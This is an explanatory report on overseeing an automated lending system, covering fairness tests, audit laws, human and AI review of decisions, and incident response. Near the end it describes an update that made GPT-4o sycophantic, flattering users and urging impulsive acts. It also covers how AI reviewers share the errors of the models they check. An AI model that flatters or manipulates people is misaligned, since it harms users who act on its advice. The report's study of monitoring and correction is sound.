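**Pooling over time** gives each group more cases. A subgroup with 20 applicants a day takes about 53 days to reach 1,065 cases, and the lender accepts that delay. Pooling can also make a change harder to detect. If the fall begins halfway through the window, the average drops by only 3 points, and detecting a drop of that size takes four times as many cases.

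Merging small groups also makes it slower to detect a problem in one of them. Suppose the lender combines three equal groups, and the approval rate falls by 6 percentage points in one of them. The combined rate falls by only 2 points, which takes about nine times as many cases to detect as a 6-point fall. Since the merged group has only three times as many cases, detection takes about three times as long.

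**Correcting for the number of tests** reduces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the 200 tests, so the lender needs about 2,750 cases in each group instead of 1,065. Collecting that many takes more than four months for the subgroup with 20 applicants a day. The lender could instead limit the expected share of its alarms that are false, for example to one in five. This detects more real gaps, but staff need time to investigate a few false alarms.

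### Fairness tests that run continuously

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the betting idea behind some drift detectors to fairness. The bet is now that two groups differ. Each round takes one decision from each group, with *Y* = 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and multiplies the stake by:

1 + *λ*(*Y*ₐ − *Y*ᵦ)

The size of the bet, *λ*, depends only on earlier rounds. If *λ* is 0.1, an approval in group A and a refusal in group B multiply the stake by 1.1. The reverse multiplies it by 0.9, and two identical decisions leave it unchanged. As before, the lender can check the stake as often as it likes and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. The risk of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

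A version of the test with a tolerance splits the stake between two bets, one that group A's rate exceeds group B's by more than the tolerance and one that group B's exceeds group A's by more than the tolerance. Chugg and colleagues show that the average wait for an alarm depends mainly on 1/(gap − tolerance)². For approval rates of 60% and 54%, the best possible bets would take about 800 pairs of decisions to raise an alarm with no tolerance, 2,300 with a tolerance of 2 points, and 36,000 with a tolerance of 5 points. At 20 pairs a day, 36,000 pairs would take nearly five years. A lender that regards a 6-point gap as unacceptable therefore needs a tolerance well below 6 points.

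Chugg and colleagues tried the basic betting test on credit default, census and health insurance data, using models that treated groups unequally. For comparison, they ran a standard test after each new batch of decisions. Without a correction for repeated testing, the standard test's false alarm rate rose far above the stated level. A correction that halved the permitted risk of a false alarm with each batch usually made it slower than the betting test to detect unfairness. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. Even the corrected test then sometimes exceeded its stated false alarm rate, but the betting test did not.

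The betting test still needs a correction when the lender watches many groups. For 200 subgroups, the alarm level rises from 20 to 4,000, and detection takes almost three times as long. Eventual detection is also guaranteed only if the gap persists, so a gap that harms a group for a fortnight and then closes may never set off an alarm.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a test that can also conclude that a system is within tolerance. After each decision it compares how well two explanations fit the data, the best one with a gap above the tolerance and the best one with a gap below it. The test stops when one fits sufficiently better. They ran it 20 times on each of several models, with a tolerance of 5 points and a budget of at most 4,000 decisions. These are some of the results for an ordinary model:

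| Comparison between men and women | True gap | Average decisions examined | Runs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as high earners, benchmark data | 17.2 points | 191 | 0% |
| Labelled as high earners, California data | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 25% |
| High earners correctly recognised, benchmark data | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 80% |

The test detects obvious violations quickly but often raises no alarm for those near the limit. Comparing the model's raw scores instead of its decisions cut the average in the California case to 708. The lender has such scores for its own system, but a gap in scores differs from a gap in approvals. Pitsiorlas and colleagues also do not claim guaranteed error rates for their stopping rule, whereas Chugg and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for theirs.

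The lender should decide in advance what to do when there is no verdict for a group. If it lets the system carry on, small groups will get less protection simply because they are small. It could instead have staff read a sample of that group's refusals while more data arrives.

### When the lender doesn't know who is in which group

All these tests require data on which group each person belongs to. Many applicants decline to give their race or sex, and the law may restrict a lender from asking.

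Suppose the lender knows that 1,000 applicants belong to group B and has approved 540 of them, while another 200 applicants are of unknown group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate bounds by supposing that everyone with missing data belongs to the group in question:

approved / (known + missing) ≤ approval rate ≤ (approved + missing) / (known + missing)

This puts group B's approval rate between 45% and 62%. If group A's rate is 60%, the ratio could be from 0.75 to 1.03, although the known cases give 0.90. The lender can narrow the range because it knows what it decided about each of the 200. If it refused 80 of them, group B's rate cannot be below 540/1,080, or 50%.

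The lender could also estimate people's groups, perhaps from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates usually make gaps in approval rates look smaller. If 20% of the people it assigns to each group belong to the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to approval, a true gap of 6 percentage points will look like 3.6. A check that flags only gaps above 4 points would then miss it.

Asking a sample of customers to volunteer the information avoids guessing, but the sample may not resemble the full customer base. Chugg and colleagues weight each observation by how common that kind of person is in the population, divided by the chance of sampling them. If half of customers live in cities but 80% of the sample does, each city customer counts as 0.625 of a person and each other customer as 2.5. Their guarantee still holds if the lender knows the sampling probabilities, although detection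 takes longer. Weighting by region doesn't correct for differences between people who volunteer and their neighbours who don't.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

In practice, the lender could not fill in half of the table of loan decisions, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. If it counted wrongful refusals from its own repayment records, it would get zero for both groups, because those records include nobody it refused. It can compare approval rates and check whether approved applicants repay at the predicted rate, but to compare error rates it needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse.

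The lender might approve a few applicants just below the cut-off to detect drift, but their results wouldn't show whether applicants well below it would repay. Approving a random sample of all refused applicants would show this. In group A, a third of refused applicants would repay. To measure that share to within 5 percentage points, the lender would have to approve about 340 of them, and about 230 would default. Those defaults would cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but people who can repay $500 may not be able to repay $5,000.

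Decisions also affect the data the lender will use later. If the system refuses most self-employed people in group B, the next model will have few repayment records from them. If that model treats uncertainty as risk, it will refuse even more of them. Similarly, cutting a customer's credit limit raises the share of their available credit that they use. The model may treat this as a sign of financial trouble and cut the limit again.

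Even the repayment rates in the table may partly result from the lender's own decisions. If the lender charges group B more interest, the higher payments may cause some of that group's defaults. Kaas and colleagues quote the argument that "statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act", so an organisation cannot justify a policy just by citing such facts.

Applicants also respond to the system. If 200 people in group B stop applying because they correctly expect a refusal, group B's approval rate rises from 62% to 77.5%. The ratio between the groups' approval rates rises from 0.82 to 1.02, although no more people have received loans. The lender should track how many people in each group apply as well as the share it approves. It should also keep its random approvals separate from its ordinary data, because they show how well people repay when the model has not selected them.

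### New York City's annual audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

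The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for their combinations, by dividing the group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this measure can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Two groups might have equal shares above the median while one has hardly anyone in the top 5%, the applicants the employer interviews.

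The law sets no minimum ratio. It also leaves much to the auditor, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a missing report or notice is lawful or a violation, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

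Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad ratio, because it could help someone bring a discrimination case. Fines for a violation come to at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case could cost far more. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. Some of these low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. But others could be hidden, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants lacked this data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Assuming these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Auditors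 are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excluded Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much came from the one publishing the audit. Auditors can use test data when real data is too scarce, and some used a random number generator to make up applicants' scores. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

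The city's own checks were weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division whose priorities include algorithmic decision-making.

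These failures of scope, data and enforcement make it hard to say what a well-run annual audit would achieve. Even a well-run audit would be slow to detect problems. If an update cut the approval rate for a group with 20 applicants a day from 60% to 54% just after an audit, the lender would refuse about 440 more of the group's applicants before the next audit. Annual averages can also hide a short failure. If the rate fell to 40% for one month and then recovered, the average for the year would be about 58%. Compared with a group that stayed at 60%, the impact ratio would be 0.97.

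## Reviewing individual decisions with people and with AI

Monitoring can show that refusals have risen, or that one group now fares worse than another, but not which customers the lender has wronged. A person or another AI system has to review individual cases to find them. The results depend on how the lender picks the cases and whether the reviewer notices the mistakes in them.

### Choosing the cases

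The strictest form of review is approval before action, where nothing takes effect until a person agrees, so an error can be stopped before it harms anyone. But at five minutes a case, approving all the lender's decisions would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Waiting can also do harm. The lender counts a baseless hold of more than 30 minutes as a serious error, so a reviewer who reaches the case after 40 minutes is too late to prevent one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore favours matching oversight to the stakes. People would approve individual decisions only above a certain value or when a vulnerable person is involved, and would otherwise watch for exceptions or review overall results.

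Reviewing only flagged cases takes much less work. A flag might come from a filter, a low confidence score or a separate monitor. But reviewers then find only the kinds of error that trigger flags. If a filter flags unusual documents, reviewing its flags won't reveal that the system misreads ordinary payslips.

Appeals draw on what customers know about their own lives. For example, a customer can see at once that a refusal letter cites somebody else's missed payment. But few people appeal against a mistake in their favour, such as a loan they can't afford. Like complaints, appeals also miss errors that people don't notice or, as Rao and colleagues note, don't know they can report.

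Appeals reveal little about the overall error rate, as US health insurance shows. Medicare Advantage is the privately run part of the public programme for older people. In 2024, its insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests to approve care in advance, according to the American Hospital Association's summary, *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that only 11.5% of denials were appealed, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Successful appeals therefore covered about 9% of all denials. The share of denials that were wrong would be about 9% if everyone with good grounds appealed, but about 80% if the appealed cases were typical. Some appeals may also have succeeded because of new paperwork rather than an original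 mistake.

### Measuring the error rate

Unless the lender reviews every decision, it needs a random sample to get an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If every decision has a 1% chance of selection, so does every serious error, including kinds nobody has thought of. The lender can then estimate the total number of errors by multiplying the number it finds by 100.

The chances need not be equal, as long as the lender knows them all and none is zero. Each error found then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

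estimated total = sum of 1/*π* over the errors found

An error with selection chance *π* adds 1/*π* to the estimate if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. The lender can't correct its flags or appeals this way because it doesn't know how likely a given error was to trigger either one, and for some errors the chance is zero.

Unequal chances make risk-weighted sampling possible. Suppose staff can review 10,000 cases a day, and a risk score places 8 of the 10 daily serious errors in the riskiest 5% of decisions:

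| How staff divide 10,000 reviews | Serious errors found per day | Standard error of a 30-day estimate (true total 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all decisions | 0.1 | 172 |
| 5,000 from the riskiest 5%, 5,000 from the rest | 0.8 | 116 |
| 8,000 from the riskiest 5%, 2,000 from the rest | 1.3 | 172 |

The last option finds 13 times as many errors as even sampling but estimates the total no more accurately, because staff check so few of the other decisions that each error found there counts as 475 in the estimate. A lender that mainly wants to repair mistakes would choose the last option, and one that mainly wants to know its error rate would choose the middle one.

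All of this assumes that reviewers judge each case correctly. If they wrongly call 1 in 1,000 good decisions seriously wrong, an even sample of 10,000 decisions a day will produce about 10 false reports and an average of 0.1 real errors. The lender would then estimate that it makes about 1,000 serious errors a day instead of 10. Having a second person check each reported error would remove most of the false reports and, at about ten cases a day, add little work. It would not catch errors that the first reviewer missed.

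### The base-rate problem

Sampling finds too few serious errors to protect many customers, so the lender might run a monitor over every decision and have staff review whatever it flags. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of the other decisions. In a day with 10 serious errors:

- real errors flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- good decisions flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
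- share of flags that are real = 9.5 / 10,009 ≈ 0.095%, or about 1 in 1,050

Reviewing the flags at five minutes each takes 834 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 104 people. Each reviewer handles 96 cases a day and comes across a serious error about once every 11 working days.

This result comes from the base rate, the share of all decisions that are bad. Good decisions outnumber seriously wrong ones by about 100,000 to 1, so the 1% rate of wrongful flags matters far more than the 95% detection rate. Catching every serious error would add only half an error a day to those found, whereas halving the wrongful flags would save 417 hours of review time a day.

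The lender has several ways to shrink the queue, all of which let more errors through:

| What staff review | Cases a day | Hours a day | Serious errors that reach a reviewer | Serious errors that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 10,009 | 834 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Flags that a second check confirms | 509 | 42 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| The riskiest fifth of flags and a random tenth of the rest | 2,803 | 234 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
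| Flags from a less sensitive monitor | 1,007 | 84 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The second check in this example confirms the flags on 90% of the real errors it receives and on 5% of the good decisions. For the risk-weighted option, we assume that the riskiest fifth of flags contains 60% of the real errors. The less sensitive monitor catches 70% of serious errors and wrongly flags 0.1% of other decisions.

On these figures the second check is by far the best option, but only if it wrongly confirms no more than 5% of the good decisions that the first monitor flagged by mistake. If it confirmed half of them, because both checks make errors on the same unusual applications, staff would have about 5,000 cases to review each day, which would take 417 hours. Risk-weighted review looks poor by comparison, but its random tenth shows the lender how many errors the ranking puts in the wrong place.

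Hospitals have had a milder version of this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes a commercial tool that hundreds of US hospitals adopted to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors using it hadn't known this because each saw only one patient's alert at a time.

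### Whether people catch the errors

Reviewers can miss an AI system's errors when the errors aren't obvious. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the mistakes. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that they could spot only by applying the rules for what counts as an emission, although the rules were on the screen.

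The lender's worst errors probably resemble the last kind, because a plausible refusal based on a misapplied policy contains no obvious slip. If its reviewers caught 31% of the 9.5 serious errors the monitor flags each day, they would correct about three.

Beck and colleagues also required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did, but also made more needless corrections. If the lender's review screen requires one click to uphold a decision and a written explanation to overturn it, reviewers will probably uphold too many.

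Needless corrections matter more when errors are rare. If reviewers wrongly overturned 1% of the good decisions in the lender's queue, they would introduce 100 errors a day and correct at most 9 or 10. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of reviewers should score both how often they catch mistakes and how often they leave correct output alone.

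**Over-reliance.** People tend to trust automated advice too much, a habit that researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. Sánchez describes an experiment on each:

- Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.
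- Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

Both experiments contained far more AI errors than doctors would see in a clinic, and no patient's care depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. Training may not remove it, since in another trial wrong suggestions from a language model still misled doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors also seem to over-rely on advice from people, as they did about as badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert.

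The problem is awkward for systems that send their least certain cases to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that an AI model answered with low confidence, 76 of them wrongly. Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but did not significantly improve it where the model was wrong. In those cases, people adopted a wrong answer from the model more often than not.

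The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, which suggests that a lender can reduce it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations are less dependable, because they can make people trust wrong answers more and help mainly when checking an answer is easier than working it out.

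Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each request for one. The audit found that the court should have refused 4% of the requests because of serious defects, and should have awarded less in another 10%. Staff had checked these requests without AI, so over-reliance on it did not cause the mistakes.

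The researchers then built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the passage in the file that supports its answer. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each. Those with the assistant gave correct answers about 5 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them. Only 11 of the reviews involved one of the gravest defects, so the evidence on those is limited. Unaided students caught eight of the 11, and students with the assistant caught nine. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes a case, so even the unaided group probably worked in better conditions than court staff do.

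**Fatigue and rare errors.** Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore a warning system altogether. These findings suggest that someone who sees a real error every 11 days will do worse than the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment, who saw errors in at least four of their ten tables.

But people can find rare things in the right conditions. Radiologists do so in breast screening, where ordinary screening detects cancer in only about 5 women in 1,000. A Swedish trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and gave radiologists 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support.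 However, the lender's target is five to seven times rarer among flagged cases than cancer was among these women, and its reviewers are unlikely to have a radiologist's training.

**Loss of skill.** Reviewers who always start from an AI system's answer may get worse at working without it. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI assistance. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Sánchez treats this as an early warning, because differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall.

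*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The trial found no significant loss of skill after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors found a sizeable polyp in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. A small decline is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The lender could guard against loss of skill by giving reviewers some cases without the system's answer, which would also show how well they judge unaided.

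A review can be a formality from the start. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about 10 seconds.

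Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. A federal court in California let a class action over the system proceed in March 2025, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025).

Reviewing 300,000 cases takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each and 25,000 hours at five minutes each. At the faster speed, one person could clear the lender's 10,009 daily flags in under three and a half hours, and every flag would be recorded as reviewed by a human. The lender therefore needs to record how long reviewers spend on each case, which documents they open and how often they disagree with the system. Appeals would not make up for careless review, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

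### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer could read all million decisions without getting tired. It is harder to establish whether it judges them well, partly because the answer depends on whose judgement is the standard. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human annotators and placed 27 in its top tier. Of those, 23 behaved much like a typical annotator and four agreed unusually closely with the human consensus. Larger models were not consistently better.

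Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two groups of people. The judge's correlation with three experts was 0.43 to 0.61, but with five online workers it was only 0.03 to 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The workers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the AI's scores did. The gap remained with a judge 64 times larger. If a supplier tells the lender that its AI reviewer "agrees with humans", the lender should ask whether those humans were experienced credit officers applying the lender's own definition of a serious error.

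An AI reviewer that agrees with experts on most cases may still miss another model's errors, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The models are now old and newer ones may differ, but the pattern suggests that better models won't automatically be more independent reviewers.

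When one of these models graded another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, often more so when they came from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

The system's errors are harder to catch in the lender's case than in a multiple-choice test, because a decision to approve or refuse has only one wrong answer. A reviewer that also gets the case wrong will therefore always agree with the system. An AI reviewer that is wrong on only 2% of all applications will still miss half of the system's errors if it is wrong on half of the applications that the system gets wrong.

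Using a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and passing cases from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains. Possible reasons include similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions. A reviewer with different information, such as a direct feed from the customer's bank, seems more promising.

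The AI reviewer is itself a control, so the lender needs evidence that it works. The lender can test it on decisions that people already know to be seriously wrong. If it catches all of 59 such cases, the lender can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of errors like them. New errors may be harder to catch, so the lender should keep adding errors found through appeals and random samples to the test. People should also check a random sample of the decisions that the AI reviewer passes.

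This evidence lapses when the reviewer changes. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI tool that looks for faults in software and can influence whether a change goes ahead. The paper's system works like an automatic version of the evidence register. When the tool's model changes, the system rejects the old evidence and marks the tool "inconclusive" until new evidence arrives. The organisation's policy then determines whether the software change is blocked or allowed as a recorded exception.

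Updating 1,000 such assessments took at most 1.62 seconds, which is fast enough for automated decisions. The experiment used stored test results and measured only speed, not how well the tool finds faults. If the lender's AI reviewer became inconclusive overnight, the lender would still have to either send a long queue to staff or run without the check while it collected new evidence.

### What people add

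Adding a person doesn't always make the result more accurate. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The results for the law students were more hopeful. Those with the assistant did better than both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of seven legal requirements, but most of the margins over the assistant were only a point or two, and the overall effect was not statistically significant. As models improve, the case for human review will probably rest less on accuracy in routine cases.

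Review depends partly on someone having the authority to overrule the system, give reasons and answer for the result. Sánchez cites a proposal that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, giving a reason other than that the system made it. The same rule would suit the lender's reviewers and make their disagreements with the system visible. The lender should ask for a reason whether they agree or disagree, because reviewers who must write one only when they disagree will learn to agree.

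People affected by a decision also need someone who will listen to arguments that the system did not take into account. One of Cigna's denials was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. His first appeal went to a doctor and failed because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read the file and ruled that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Review by a human was not enough on its own, and the appeal succeeded when the reviewer had the file, the expertise and no stake in the original decision.

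Novel cases are the other main reason to involve people. If a flood destroys an applicant's payslips, the lender may have no similar case in its data, and its AI reviewer may handle the case no better than the system it is checking. A person can telephone the employer, accept other proof of income or decide that the rule makes no sense in this case. There is little direct evidence of how much better people do in such cases, and Sánchez treats doctors' ability to draw out a patient's circumstances as a hypothesis. But a human reviewer can at least gather facts missing from the file, and ask how many other applicants the flood affected and whether the system has already refused them.

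## Corrective controls: stopping, reversing and repairing

Suppose the lender installs an update that misreads the income of some self-employed customers, making 2% of all its decisions wrong, or 20,000 a day. Staff find the fault 24 hours later, when they review a random sample of decisions. Managers take eight hours to confirm it and agree on a response, and engineers take another four to stop the system. In those 36 hours the lender has made 30,000 wrong decisions, and stopping the system does not correct any of them.

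Twelve of those 36 hours went on deciding and stopping, and the lender could have saved most of them by settling beforehand who does what. Emett and colleagues recommend that every AI tool have a named owner with both the authority to change it and accountability for the results, and that organisations agree on how staff should escalate problems. The lender's plan might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | What the lender can set in advance |
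|---|---|---|
| Contain the fault | Software, or whoever is on duty | The number of errors that triggers a pause |
| Restore an earlier version | Head of credit operations | Which version to return to, and the checks it must pass |
| Find the affected decisions | Risk team | How far back to search |
| Repair or compensate | Head of customer service | Standard payments, and a budget for larger ones |
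| Find the cause | An investigator from outside the team that built the system | A deadline for starting |
| Change the control | The control's owner and a second approver | A new test for this fault |
| Test and resume | Chief risk officer | The pass mark and the stages of release |

Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it, because the lender loses only a few hours of service if an analyst pauses it needlessly, while a manager who restarts it too early may repeat the incident. The head of credit operations is also responsible for the volume of lending, which is a reason to give the restart decision to someone else.

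### Containing the fault

A random 1% sample contains 10,000 decisions a day and would normally include a serious error about once every ten days. The lender could pause the system automatically if reviewers confirm five in one day. If errors are independent, the normal error rate would trigger a pause about once in 36,000 years. If staff review sampled decisions around the clock as the system makes them, they would find the fifth error about 36 minutes after the 2% fault begins, on average. By then the lender would have made about 500 wrong decisions, instead of 30,000.

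This trigger works only for large faults. If serious errors merely doubled, the sample would almost never contain five in a day, and the lender would have to rely on its slower charts and someone's judgement. A second reviewer also has to confirm each error before it counts towards the five.

The lender may be able to contain a fault by switching off only part of the system. It could stop the system from cutting credit limits, because postponing a cut for two days usually costs little. It could also have staff handle loan applications from self-employed people and let the system handle the rest, provided the fault affects only that group.

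On 20 April 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came to an impassable flooded stretch of road. Waymo made operational changes the same day, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. It reported a recall to the regulator 11 days later.

**Lost service.** If the lender stops all decisions for 12 hours, 500,000 pile up. At five minutes each, staff would need more than 41,000 hours to clear them. Some waiting customers need money that day, and fraudulent payments may get through while nobody is placing holds.

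The lender could instead fall back on a simpler system, such as an old scorecard that adds up points for income and repayment history. Suppose the scorecard gets 1 in every 1,000 decisions seriously wrong, which amounts to 1,000 errors a day. Switching to it makes sense if the main system is making 20,000 such errors a day. But if the main system is making 100 a day, ten times its limit, switching would multiply the errors by ten. The lender would then do better to restrict one type of action.

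An untested fallback may fail when it is needed. A lender's fallback scorecard, for example, may require data in a format that the lender abandoned last year. Human fallbacks also fail. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The lender can reduce the risk of a failed fallback by sending a small share of ordinary decisions through it every week and reviewing the results.

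If each decision takes 30 seconds, the lender has about 350 in progress at any moment. An abrupt stop might leave a customer with a payment on hold and no review scheduled, or with a signed loan and no money. The system should therefore have two ways to stop. One refuses new cases but finishes those in progress. The other halts everything at once when a fault is too dangerous to let those cases finish. After an abrupt stop, staff need a list of unfinished cases showing the last completed step in each, so that they can complete or undo the work.

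### Restoring an earlier version

When engineers roll back an AI system, they have to restore the model, prompt, thresholds and tools together. If they bring back last week's model but keep this week's prompt, they create a combination that nobody has tested. Knight Capital made its runaway trading worse by removing new code from the servers that were working properly. Engineers also need valid evidence that the earlier version is fair and safe, and the original evidence may no longer apply if the mix of customers has changed.

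A rollback can take time even when engineers know exactly what to restore. If the lender moved its decisions back to the old version at a steady rate over 24 hours, it would make another 10,000 wrong decisions, so it should contain the fault before starting the rollback.

OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this timeline:

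- **Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April:** OpenAI released the update.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff monitored usage, internal signals and feedback from users, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

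Monitoring after release detected the fault about two days after the rollout finished, and correction took roughly two more. That was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback changed later answers but could not undo a resignation or family quarrel that an earlier answer had encouraged. In its account, OpenAI mentions no attempt to find people who had acted on such advice.

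### Finding every affected decision

The lender made 1.5 million decisions in the 36 hours, and 30,000 of them were wrong. Reading them all would take 125,000 hours, so the lender needs records that let software narrow the search. For each decision it should keep:

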